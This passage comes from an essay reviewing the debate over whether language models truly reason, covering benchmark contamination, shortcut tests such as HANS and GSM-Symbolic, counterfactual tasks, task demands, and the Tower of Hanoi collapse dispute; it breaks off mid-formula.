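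| Contest | Model | Out before the contest? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| USAMO, March 2025 | Best of the earlier models | Yes | just under 5 |
| USAMO, March 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, May version | No | 30 |
| International olympiad, July 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 32 |
| International olympiad, July 2025 | GPT-5 | No | 38 |
| Putnam, December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | Yes | 86 |
| USAMO, March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | 74 |
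| USAMO, March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | Same month | 95 |
| USAMO, March 2026 | GPT-5.5 | No | 98 |

The figures from December 2025 onwards come from *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), an account of MathArena's second year. The jury of the Putnam, a US competition for undergraduates, marked the model's solutions knowing that an AI system had written them. The score would have put it among the top three human entrants. For the Putnam, the model ran inside a program designed for writing and checking proofs. For the international olympiad, the researchers let each model choose the best of its 32 attempts at each problem, and one judge guessed that scores would have fallen below 10 percent without this.

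The starting point is also somewhat uncertain. Petrov and colleagues list Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored about 25 percent, as available before the 2025 problems came out, while *Beyond Benchmarks* puts the best earlier model just below 5 percent. Most of the rise remains with either starting point.

The choice of marker also affects the scores, because language models tend to mark too generously. When Petrov and colleagues asked o3-mini to mark its own 2025 proofs, it gave them 19.5 points, while human judges had given them 0.9. In 2026 the MathArena researchers used three models as a jury, but then reviewed all the solutions by hand. Gemini 3.1 Pro had given its own proofs 86 percent, and the review lowered this to 74. A bias of 12 percentage points could not have produced the rise from 5 percent, and the human review removed most of it anyway.

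The exact-item claim can't explain these results. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out in February 2026 and scored 74 percent on problems from March. GPT-5.5 came out in April, so a deflationist may say that it had read the solutions, but that would explain only its three-point gain over GPT-5.4, which had already scored 95 percent in the month of the contest. The near-copy claim explains the results little better. Near-copies probably account for some marks somewhere, as they may on AIME, but they could explain a score of 74 percent on a six-problem olympiad only if the organizers had overlooked similar problems online for most of the paper.

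The familiar-method claim could still be true. After the models' failure in 2025, developers had good reason to train them on proofs, and a deflationist who attributes the later improvement entirely to that training may well be right. But an inflationist also expects a capable learner to improve with practice, so the improvement is about equally probable on both views and does little to favor either. It does count against any claim made in 2025 that the failure showed a permanent limit.

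### How new a problem has to be

The remaining dispute is about what counts as new. Grzankowski and colleagues illustrate it with the false-belief task, a story used to test whether someone can tell that another person is mistaken. Changing the characters' names is a minor variation, so a model that has seen the original has nearly seen the new version. A different scene, with different people believing different things, is a major variation. They say that how much a story must vary to count as new is "a murky theoretical question", which a deflationist who relies on such tests should ideally be able to answer.

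The testers disagree about whether solving a problem by a familiar method counts against a model. Balunovic and colleagues say that new competition problems demand new high-level strategies, while altered versions of old problems reuse the same reasoning. They don't demonstrate this, and contestants who have practised on twenty years of past papers might doubt that new problems demand new strategies. Srivastava and colleagues count it as genuine learning when a model picks up a general strategy from similar problems, and say that their test should measure this. If they are right, the familiar-method claim describes how the model acquired its ability and gives no reason to deny that it has one.

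The strongest argument against explaining a model's success as memorization is that people learn in the same way. Olympiad contestants practise on old problems for years, and nobody concludes from this that they can't reason. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that previous exposure also affects how people do on psychological tests, and that even creative work depends heavily on imitating and recombining earlier work. They also reject the argument that a model cannot be reasoning because its training text was full of similar reasoning problems. Completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" with the right word is a logical task as well as a prediction. A model trained on such sentences may fail to learn logic from them, but the training does not prevent it from doing so.

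A deflationist can fairly answer that the quantities differ. A contestant may work through a few thousand problems, while a model can train on vastly more. With enough examples, almost any competition problem will be similar to one that somebody has already solved, and a system good at finding and adapting the closest example could solve problems that a person has to think through. On this view, practice explains the success of both, but the model gets much less out of each example.

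This version of the claim is useful because it makes a testable prediction. If models succeed by adapting close examples, their scores should fall faster than people's as problems move away from what each has practised. To measure that distance, researchers would need to see the training text, so they would again have to use models like Llemma, whose developers publish it. They could count how many solved problems of each kind the text contains and check whether the model's success rises with the count. They would also need people with a known amount of practice to attempt the same problems. However, closeness can also hurt, since the models Malek and colleagues tested did worse on a trivial puzzle when it resembled a famous one.

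Even without such a measure, deflationists can say in advance which problems they think models will not learn to solve through practice. The clearest candidates are unsolved mathematical problems, because training text cannot contain their solutions, although it may contain every method needed to solve them.

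## Explaining success as shortcuts

A model can solve problems it has never seen without having the capacity a test is meant to measure, because a shortcut can work on new questions as well as old ones. A student who always picks the longest option on a multiple-choice exam may pass without knowing the subject, and will pass next year's exam too if the examiner still makes the correct answers longest. To find a shortcut, researchers have to change the task so that the shortcut stops working but the capacity would still be enough.

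Grzankowski and colleagues describe a robustness strategy, in which a model's failure on a changed version of a task means that the capacity being tested is no longer the best explanation of its earlier successes. They compare such a model to a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other instructors' tests. The tutor would reasonably wonder whether the student was cheating or had memorized answers to questions the tutor kept reusing.

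Explaining success as a shortcut is most convincing when researchers can name the shortcut, because they can then predict particular wrong answers. A model that relies on the shortcut should do well where the shortcut works and badly where it doesn't, while a model that has the capacity but applies it inconsistently should make scattered mistakes. Errors that occur exactly where the shortcut fails are therefore much more likely if the model relies on the shortcut.

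The strategy begs the question when the definition of the capacity already contains the conclusion. Grzankowski and colleagues call this the specificity problem and illustrate it with belief. People usually feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts what they believe. A theorist who defines belief to include this discomfort will deny that a model has beliefs, while one who requires only simple assertions or context-sensitive choices may have to grant beliefs to a chess computer. Similarly, if a reasoner is defined as something that never makes mistakes, a single mistake shows that a model can't reason. By that definition people can't reason either, since they often commit the conjunction fallacy, judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone.

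### Two tests from 2019

Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen gave an early and convincing example of the strategy in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019). They studied systems trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, using MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs labeled by people. They suspected that the systems had learned to answer yes whenever the second sentence contained only words from the first. That rule often works, but "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor".

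To check, they built a test called HANS, with 30,000 sentence pairs. In half of them, the word-overlap rule or one of two narrower versions of it gives the wrong answer. The four systems they tested included Google's BERT, a leading language model of the time, which scored about 84 percent on ordinary MNLI questions. On HANS, the systems were almost always right when the rule gave the right answer. When the rule gave the wrong answer, they were right less than 10 percent of the time in most cases. Guessing would have scored 50 percent, so carelessness can't easily explain the errors.

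The result is weaker evidence about what such systems could learn. When the researchers added examples like those in HANS to the training data, scores on HANS rose sharply, which suggests that MNLI had contained too few sentences that broke the rule. In 2020 McCoy, Junghyun Min and Linzen trained 100 copies of BERT on MNLI, varying only the random elements of the training. All 100 scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent on MNLI, but they scored anywhere from 0 to 66 percent on examples that tested whether they recognized that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". The MNLI scores therefore did not show which copies had learned something about word order.

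Larger models relied on the rule less. In *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable* (2022), Chenglei Si and colleagues gave GPT-3 a few worked examples and found that the gap between its ordinary score and its HANS score was much smaller than in smaller models trained on the task. Inflationists often say that a failure is limited to the current model, which implies that later models will do better, and in this case one did.

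Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao found a cruder shortcut, also in 2019. The test they used gave a system a claim, a reason for it and two possible assumptions, and the system had to choose the assumption that made the reason support the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right assumption is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. BERT's best score was 77 percent, three points below the average for untrained people.

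Niven and Kao then gave BERT only the two assumptions, without the claim or the reason. Nobody could solve the task by reasoning from these alone, yet BERT scored as much as 71 percent. Words such as "not" appeared more often in the right assumption than in the wrong one, and BERT had learned to rely on them. The researchers removed this cue by adding a copy of each item with the claim negated and the right and wrong assumptions exchanged, so that every word appeared equally often in right and wrong assumptions. BERT's best score fell to 53 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

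The assumptions-only score shows that the cue could produce most of the success by itself. This makes the case stronger than the drop alone would have, because negated claims might be harder and an inflationist could have attributed the drop to that. The assumptions-only test is the kind of check that Mayo recommends.

### Familiar tasks with altered rules

Chatbots such as GPT-4 do many tasks for which nobody has identified a simple cue. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues (2023) therefore tested for a broader kind of shortcut, a procedure that works only under the usual conditions. They changed a rule in each of 11 tasks. For example, models had to add numbers in base 9 instead of base 10, predict the output of a version of Python that counts list positions from one instead of zero, and judge chess openings in which knights and bishops had swapped starting squares.

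The researchers also checked whether the models did worse only because they had misunderstood the new rule, by asking simpler questions that anyone who had grasped it could answer, such as which number comes next in base 9. For arithmetic, GPT-4 answered these questions almost perfectly but was much worse at adding in base 9 than in base 10. Across the 11 tasks, the models usually did better than chance under the altered rules, but substantially and consistently worse than under the usual ones.

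A model that could only recite would fail completely in base 9, so the models' partial success there shows some ability that carried over. But a model with a fully general grasp of addition should add almost as well in base 9 as in base 10. Scores were also better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which almost nobody uses, so performance depended on practice and not just on whether the base was 10. Practice surely matters for people too, and most would add slowly and badly in base 9. But a person with pencil, paper and time could probably find the answer, and the fairest comparison would give the models the same opportunity. The dispute over altered alphabets in letter-string puzzles involves a similar question.

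### GSM-Symbolic

The most widely cited use of the robustness strategy is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, October 2024), written mostly by researchers at Apple. They turned 100 of the GSM8K school arithmetic problems into templates by replacing the names and numbers with variables, then generated 50 versions of each, 5,000 questions in all. Each version needs the same steps as the original, so someone who can solve one should be able to solve the rest. The researchers tested 25 models, giving them eight worked examples before each question. Except with OpenAI's two o1 models, they also made the model choose the most probable next token every time, so that chance could not explain why its answers varied.

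Mirzadeh and colleagues report that every model did worse on the new versions, but their full results show 22 drops and three rises. Gemma-7b and its instruction-tuned version have exactly the same score and spread on the new questions, as do the two versions of Llama3-8b, so one row in each pair was probably copied from the other. Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. The researchers also made harder sets. In a problem about the price of a phone call, one harder version added a further price cut for long calls and a discount on large bills. Another set, GSM-NoOp, added a statement that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer.

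| Model | 100 originals | New names and numbers | Two added clauses | Irrelevant statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues took the overall pattern as support for the hypothesis that the models are incapable of genuine logical reasoning and instead try to replicate reasoning steps from their training data. The figures in the table support this unevenly. New names and numbers barely affected GPT-4o and o1-mini, and o1-preview coped well with two extra clauses. The conclusion about the best models rests mainly on the results for problems with irrelevant statements added.

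Whether the smaller drops are statistically significant depends on the assumptions behind the test. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the 5,000 questions as 50 sets of 100 and used a one-sample t-test to check whether the average of the 50 scores differed from the model's score on the originals. This test treats the original score as a fixed number. In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025), Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov objected that the original score comes from just 100 questions, so it is itself an estimate, and a test should allow for error in both scores. Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that they think their own assumptions are reasonable, but concede that the results are not statistically significant under their critics' assumptions.

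Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, went further and reran 20 of the open models. One of them, Gemma-2-9b-it, solved 86 percent of the originals and 82.6 percent of the new versions. Its scores on the 50 sets varied by about 3 points, so their average is uncertain by only about 0.4 points, and the gap of 3.4 points looks about eight times as large as the expected error. But a score of 86 on 100 questions is uncertain by about 3.5 points, because a different choice of 100 questions could easily have included three or four more that the model gets wrong, so a gap of this size is unremarkable.

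Długosz and colleagues used a statistical model that gives each of the 100 question types its own baseline difficulty and estimates how much the odds of a right answer change on new versions. To measure the uncertainty, they resampled the question types 2,000 times, keeping each original together with its 50 versions. The versions are not independent evidence, since a model that fails one will often fail the others. On this analysis, the drop for Gemma-2-9b-it had a p-value of 0.23, far above the usual threshold of 0.05. Only 8 of the 20 models had drops that were statistically significant at that threshold. About one in 20 would be expected to reach it by luck, and after a correction for this only Phi-2 remained, with a fall from 60 to 39.7 percent.

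Długosz and colleagues also found that the new questions contain larger numbers than the originals. Mirzadeh and colleagues had noticed a small increase in the size of the answers, but judged it harmless because models such as Gemma2-9B calculate almost perfectly with numbers of that size. This seems right for Gemma2-9B, whose drop had nothing to do with number size. But when Długosz and colleagues allowed for number size, four of the eight significant drops stopped being significant. Phi-2 had dropped by 20 points, but when they asked it to write a short program instead of doing the sums itself, it scored 66.6 percent on the new versions and 63 percent on the originals. Trouble with arithmetic therefore explains its drop better than an inability to work out which sums to do.

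This correction is important, but it does not show that the drops were imaginary. In the re-run, 19 of the 20 models scored lower on the new versions, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points. The 19 drops are not independent, because every model answered the same 100 originals, and if those happened to be slightly easy, every model would drop. Still, the pattern fits a small real effect that a test with 100 question types often can't detect. Number size also explains less than the count of four suggests. For Gemma-2b, the odds of a right answer on the new versions were 0.42 times the odds on the originals before the adjustment and 0.49 times afterwards. That small change was enough to cross the threshold for statistical significance. The estimate for Phi-3.5-mini changed most clearly, from 0.33 to 0.59.

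Mirzadeh and colleagues also defend their conclusion with an argument that doesn't depend on averages. They say that a true reasoner who solves the original problem should solve every renamed version, and one who fails it should fail them all. Gemma2-9b gets some versions right and others wrong. The statistical critique doesn't undermine this observation, but they judge the model by the definition that allows no slips. They admit in a footnote that people also vary, but say the variation must be extremely small for such simple sums. They didn't test any people, so their step from inconsistency to an absence of reasoning rests on a guess about how consistently schoolchildren would answer.

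The results with irrelevant statements are harder to dismiss. Długosz and colleagues did not re-examine them, and GPT-4o's fall of 32 points is much too large to be due to sampling. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and gave 185. We would expect this kind of error from a model that uses a specific shortcut, turning every number it meets into an operation. Most models still made such errors when the researchers supplied eight worked solutions to other versions of the same problem. An inflationist can reply that people expect a question to contain only what they need, and may be misled too. That is plausible for some items, though not for the kiwi problem. One item asks how much more ten sourdough loaves cost than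 ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and a reader could fairly wonder whether to leave out the donated ones.

Distracting text also affects some models much more than others. In *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations*, Chatziveroglou, Yun and Kelleher (2025) filled up to 90 percent of a model's available input with encyclopaedia pages, financial statements and news articles, and counted how many GSM8K problems it solved. GPT-4o solved 35 fewer out of 56, and o1-preview solved two fewer. When they added a few harmless details to the problem itself, GPT-4o did no worse. They drew a new sample of 56 questions for each experiment, so differences of two or three questions mean little, but the gap between 35 and two is meaningful. Whatever made GPT-4o so easy to distract was much weaker in o1-preview, which was trained to reason at length, so a deflationist can't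 assume that a shortcut found in one model explains another's successes.

### Predictions from the training objective

Most appeals to shortcuts come after someone has seen a surprising success or failure. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy and colleagues tried to work out in advance where language models would do well or badly, based on their training to predict the next word. They reasoned that this training should make models do better when the right answer is a probable piece of text, and better on tasks that are common on the internet than on equally simple rare ones. Both predictions concern tasks that a fixed procedure solves, where the probability of the answer ought not to matter.

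One task was decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of messages when the answer was a probable sentence and 13 percent when it was an improbable one. It also did far better with a shift of 13, which is common online, than with a shift of 12, which is rare, even though the procedure is the same.

OpenAI trained o1 to reason through problems, which made it a good further test. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, gave o1-preview some of the same tasks, and the effect of answer probability remained. On shift ciphers, accuracy rose from 47 percent for the least probable answers to 92 percent for the most probable. On all four tasks where answer probability varied, the model tended to use more hidden reasoning tokens when the answer was improbable.

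The effect of task frequency at first seemed to have disappeared in o1. On five pairs of tasks, such as forming acronyms from the first or the second letter of each word, o1 scored about as well on the rare task as on the common one. McCoy and colleagues suspected that the tasks were too easy to reveal a difference. This auxiliary hypothesis could have been just an excuse to protect their prediction, but they tested it. When they gave o1 lists of words all beginning with *i*, so that it had to compare later letters, it sorted them substantially better into alphabetical order than into reverse order. With less probable messages, it also did better on ciphers with a shift of 13 than on those with a shift of 12. Even on the easy acronyms, where it was right 100 percent of the time for first letters and 99.9 percent for second letters, it used far more reasoning tokens for second letters. For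 three of the five task types, however, the token counts for the common and rare versions were almost identical.

This explanation does better than most appeals to shortcuts on the four questions for any auxiliary hypothesis. It has independent support, since nobody disputes that developers train models to predict text. It also made a new prediction, which researchers checked on several models. The explanation tested in HANS does nearly as well, because McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen named the shortcuts before testing for them. "Pattern matching" in the GSM-Symbolic sense does worse, because it is vague about which questions a model should get wrong and could have explained almost any drop in accuracy.

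The follow-up on o1 was an easier test to pass than the original. McCoy and colleagues say that o1 should do well on these tasks because OpenAI optimized it for reasoning, but should still show traces of next-word prediction because its training probably included that too. Both the improvement and the remaining traces fit this account, and if the traces had vanished, its defenders could have said that the reasoning training had overwhelmed them. The account would be easier to test if it predicted how large the remaining effect should be for a given mixture of training, but OpenAI has not published the mixture.

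Deflationists who cite this work have trouble with the fourth question, whether they would accept such an explanation from the other side. A bias towards probable answers explains why o1 fails some ciphers, but not why it decodes 47 percent of the messages with the least probable answers. A system that merely wrote plausible sentences would almost never produce an improbable one exactly, so o1 must be carrying out something like the decoding procedure, with probability sometimes overriding it. People also find a scrambled message easier to read when the original makes sense. The finding is therefore good evidence about how models go wrong, but much weaker evidence that they lack the capacity.

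Evidence from later models is less direct, but it points the same way. In the tests with altered riddles and trivialized puzzles, models, including some from 2025 and 2026, often gave a familiar, highly probable answer instead of the correct but less familiar one. The next-word account predicts this, though memory of the particular puzzles may explain much of it. The cipher tasks better separate the effect of probability from that of memory, because a model is unlikely to have memorized the improbable sentences. A rerun on current models would need tasks hard enough to produce errors, since o1 was already close to perfect on most of the easy versions. If a model made as many errors on common variants as on rare ones, and used as many tokens on each, the training objective would no longer explain its mistakes.

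## Explaining failure as a limit of the test

An inflationist who excuses a model's failure by distinguishing competence from performance has to say what kept the model from showing its competence. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf name three kinds of obstacle: task demands, too little computation during the test, and interference from another mechanism inside the model.

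A task demand can be as small as the form of a question. A researcher testing whether a model can tell "Every child has studied" from "Every child have studied" might ask which sentence is better English and want the answer 1 or 2. The model then has to interpret the question and match a sentence to a number, as well as keep track of the verb. If the researcher instead compares the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences, only the verb matters. Millière and Rathkopf call a demand genuine if it lowers the score, and genuinely auxiliary if it is conceptually independent of the capacity being tested. Judging sentences explicitly meets both conditions here, because a speaker can follow a rule of grammar without being able to discuss it.

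Computation matters because a model does only a limited amount of it for each token. Theoretical work shows that a model of the standard design can't solve many step-by-step problems if it has to answer immediately, and intermediate tokens give it more steps. Millière and Rathkopf also describe Huginn, an experimental model that can repeat its internal calculation before producing a word. Huginn had to complete a sentence about someone who puts glow sticks in jars and needs larger jars because something is too big. Given the same question, it preferred "jars" after a few repetitions and "glow sticks" after more.

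Bilingual children may do badly on a vocabulary test in one language because words from the other interfere. Researchers found something comparable in small networks that they trained to do clock arithmetic. A network could learn a general method and still do badly on new sums, because answers it had memorized earlier interfered until further training removed them. Outsiders can seldom check whether interference explains a large commercial model's failure, since they would have to look inside the model.

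The linguist Roni Katzir took the opposite position in a 2023 reply to Steven Piantadosi, holding that a model's failures are failures of competence. One reason someone might give is that people have separate faculties such as memory and attention, so a weakness in one can hide a strength in another, whereas a language model presumably has no such faculties. Millière and Rathkopf reply that any explanation of a mechanism leaves some causes out, and those causes can lower performance whether or not the system has faculties. The Huginn result supports their reply, because giving the same model more computation should not have produced the right answer if every failure were a failure of competence. But it shows only that some failures are limits of performance, so an inflationist still has to argue this for each failure.

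### Grammar and letter puzzles

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, took their approach from research on children. Infants of six to nine months look towards an object when someone names it, long before they can say the name. Hu and Frank predicted that extra demands would similarly hurt weak models more than strong ones. They tested four abilities, each in a more demanding and a less demanding way, in 13 openly available models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

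For grammar, the researchers either asked the model which of two sentences was more grammatical or compared the probabilities it gave the two sentences. For word prediction, they either asked which word was likely to come next or read off the probability of the right word. The other two abilities were completing patterns of digits and solving trick sums, such as finding the price of a coat if a chair and a coat cost 13 dollars together and the chair costs 10 dollars more. For these, they either had the model write its own answer or checked which of several given answers it gave the highest probability.

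The less demanding method generally gave better results, and the gap narrowed as models grew. This narrowing was statistically significant for digit patterns (p = 0.009), word prediction (p = 0.005) and, narrowly, grammar (p = 0.046), but not for the trick sums. In the Pythia family, however, the gap stayed roughly constant in three of the four tasks. Hu and Frank also tested OLMo 7B at ten points in its training, and both abilities they measured appeared earlier with the less demanding method.

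This tests the excuse, because the researchers removed the obstacle and kept the model the same. The test works best for grammar, where the paired sentences are nearly identical and a model that knew nothing about grammar would choose correctly only half the time. The trick sums are less convincing. The small models gave the right answer a slightly higher probability than the tempting wrong one, but they gave other, stranger answers a much higher probability than either. Limiting the choice to two answers therefore gives credit to a model that would almost never have produced the right one, and it removes part of the problem as well as the obstacle.

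If explicit questions mainly hurt small models, as Hu and Frank's result suggests, inflationists cannot easily blame the questions for a large model's failure. The 13 models in the study were also all base models, not yet trained to follow instructions, so direct questions were probably harder for them than for a chatbot. Still, Hu and Frank's findings give some reason to doubt failures found by asking models directly about grammar, particularly in weaker models. They list Katzir among the researchers who have tested models this way.

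Another dispute about grammar was about whether people and models had received the same preparation. Yair Lakretz and colleagues reported in 2022 that people did better than language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in nested sentences, such as "The keys that the man near the cars holds are rusty". Andrew Lampinen pointed out in 2023 that the people had received substantial instructions, training and feedback, while the models had seen the sentences without any introduction. When he put a few examples in the models' prompts, according to Millière and Rathkopf, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences more deeply nested than those the people had seen.

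The models stopped failing once Lampinen removed the obstacle he had blamed. A deflationist may object that the examples taught the models the rule, but that would also weaken the human result, since the training could equally have taught the people. The exchange shows that the original comparison couldn't support the conclusion that models handle nested grammar worse than people, though it doesn't show that they handle it as people do.

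The dispute over letter strings is harder to settle. Taylor Webb and colleagues reported in 2023 that models matched or beat the average person on several kinds of analogy. In one kind, the solver sees ABC become ABE and has to say what MNO becomes (the answer is MNQ). Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, so that the familiar sequence no longer helped, as with adding in base 9. The models did worse, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that they lacked a general ability to reason by analogy.

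Webb and colleagues replied in 2024 that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the new alphabet, which language models do badly without a tool such as a program. They tested this explanation by letting GPT-4 write and run code, and reported that it then did about as well as people. But the code may have done more than count, since a program that finds the letter two places after O in a shuffled alphabet also solves much of the puzzle. A narrower test would print each letter's position next to it and leave the rest to the model.

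It is also unclear whether counting is irrelevant to analogical reasoning. Millière and Rathkopf note that people also have to keep track of steps through the shuffled alphabet, but can look back at it as often as they like. They say only that this difference could explain the gap between people and models. Counting is a separate demand if Lewis and Mitchell took analogical reasoning to be the ability to notice that the last letter has moved two places, but if they meant the ability to carry the pattern over to any ordering, following an unfamiliar order is part of what they were testing.

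### The Tower of Hanoi collapse

The best-known dispute of this kind began in June 2025, when researchers at Apple published a test built on puzzles. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles its length.

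In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked models to write out every move of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and checked each move with a program. They collected 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size and allowed Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens. Claude 3.7 Sonnet in thinking mode was almost perfect with five disks, but models began to fail at seven or eight, and accuracy soon fell to zero. Accuracy collapsed similarly on three other puzzles. Near the point of collapse, the models also wrote shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. The researchers concluded that these models had failed to develop general problem-solving abilities.

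They also put a method for solving the puzzle in the prompt, so the models only had to follow instructions. This should have made the puzzle much easier, but the models failed at about the same number of disks. When critics suggested that the models already knew the famous solution to the Tower of Hanoi, the researchers repeated the test with a less familiar puzzle about swapping checkers and got the same result.

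Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied within days that the models had run into limits on the length of their output. A solution for 15 disks has 32,767 moves, which at about 10 tokens per move takes more than 300,000 tokens, far more than the models could write. Lawsen instead asked several models for a short program that would print that solution, and reported very high accuracy using fewer than 5,000 tokens.

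The comment contains a good objection, but it is a weak study. Lawsen gives no exact scores and says the budget did not allow enough trials for firm statistics. Lawsen credits Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's language models, with most of the writing. An earlier version also miscalculated the lengths because it assumed that models had to rewrite the full list at each step of their reasoning. The corrected calculation undermines the original argument, as the table shows. The table's last two columns give the chance of a perfect solution if a model is equally likely to get each move right.

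| Disks | Moves | Tokens at 10 per move | Perfect solution, 99% right per move | Perfect solution, 99.9% right per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | under 0.01% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | about 0 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | about 0 | about 0 |

A list of moves for 12 disks fits into 64,000 tokens, and a list for eight takes up about 4 percent of that limit. The limit can explain failures above 12 disks but not the collapse at eight. Shojaee and colleagues removed the sizes above 12 from a later version of their paper, and the collapse remained.

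Lawsen acknowledges in the corrected comment that the models failed well before the limit, and suggests instead that they decided to stop early. The comment cites a replication posted on Twitter in which a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". If this explained the failures in general, failed answers should be correct up to the point where they break off. Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move came early, at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks and within the first 100 or so of 1,023 with ten. This isn't conclusive, because a checker could record a wrong move when a model had skipped some moves without saying so. But Srivastava and colleagues give an example that is hard to read as a decision to save space. A small model, Qwen3-4B, made an illegal move at move 23 of a seven-disk puzzle, trying to put disk 5 on top of disk 3. It then wrote 40 more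 moves and said after move 63 that it had finished, although the puzzle takes 127.

Lawsen's short-program test removes the long output but has a different weakness. Programs that solve the Tower of Hanoi are standard teaching examples, so a model could write one from memory. A correct program is therefore little evidence that the model can reason about the puzzle. A fairer test would change a rule, for instance by forbidding direct moves between two of the pegs, so that the best-known program no longer works.

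Lawsen was right about another of the puzzles. In the river crossing, pairs of actors and agents have to cross in a boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there. Shojaee and colleagues included cases with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution, and counted the models' answers as failures. They later dropped these cases, but replied that models were already mostly failing at three pairs, where the solution takes only 11 moves.

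### Testing whether shorter outputs help

Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether randomness caused the failures. A model normally picks each token partly at random, so a long list of moves gives it many chances to pick a bad one. Researchers can set the "temperature" to zero, which makes the model always take the most probable token. DeepSeek-R1 did no better at this setting. It failed every eight-disk puzzle, while with random choice it solved 18.2 percent of them, at most four successes out of 25 or fewer usable answers. The difference may be luck, but there is no sign that randomness caused the collapse.

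Setting the temperature to zero doesn't address the complaint about output length, since the model still has to write the whole list. It also removes only the errors that come from random sampling. A model whose internal calculations are slightly wrong will sometimes rank the wrong token highest, and at temperature zero it will output that token.

In July 2025, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues tested more directly whether output length explained the failures. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the last one had reached. They ran ten trials for each size from three to ten disks, and the model still failed consistently from about eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns and discussed the puzzle, they began to struggle at four disks, often making legal moves back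 and forth without making progress.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues conclude that output length can't be the whole explanation, which seems right for eight disks. But their method doesn't test whether small errors accumulate. Ten requests for ten moves still require 100 correct moves, and one mistake ruins the solution. As the table shows, a model that gets 99 percent of its moves right will usually solve five disks and almost never solve ten, without any sudden loss of ability. The sharp drop in success comes partly from the number of moves, which roughly doubles with each added disk.

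The river-crossing results were very different. On solvable cases alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs and a boat for four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. The 100-pair puzzle takes about 200 moves, but it may be easy, because one pair can stay with the boat and ferry the others over one pair at a time. The result shows that a model can write hundreds of correct moves if they repeat a simple pattern, which further weakens the claim that length alone caused the collapse.

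In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (October 2025), Su, Marques and colleagues limited the puzzle to eight disks and allowed 30,000 tokens, and no answer was cut off. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models collapsed anyway. The researchers then had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 make one move at a time in a simulated puzzle, which showed them the new position after each move and blocked illegal moves. The models no longer had to write out a long list of moves or remember where the disks were, yet they collapsed at fewer disks than before. They tended to return to earlier positions and repeat the moves they had made there.

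These results are strong evidence against blaming the output limit, though they come from single runs on one puzzle. It is less clear why the models failed. Su and colleagues suggest that the models were following fixed patterns rather than reasoning. However, their setup introduced a new difficulty by giving the model the full history of its earlier moves at every step. A model may lose track of the current position in this growing record for reasons unrelated to planning.

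### Small errors over many moves

In November 2025, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues removed that difficulty in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* by making a separate request for every move. Each request included only the current position, the previous move and a written strategy. They used GPT-4.1 mini, which OpenAI did not train to reason at length. Several copies answered each request, and the system accepted a move once it had three more votes than any other. It discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, which the researchers had found to be signs of confusion. The system solved the puzzle with 20 disks, making more than a million moves without an error.

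The voting works because errors in separate answers are mostly independent. If each answer is right with probability *p* and there is only one competing wrong answer, the chance that the right one gets ahead by *k* votes is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

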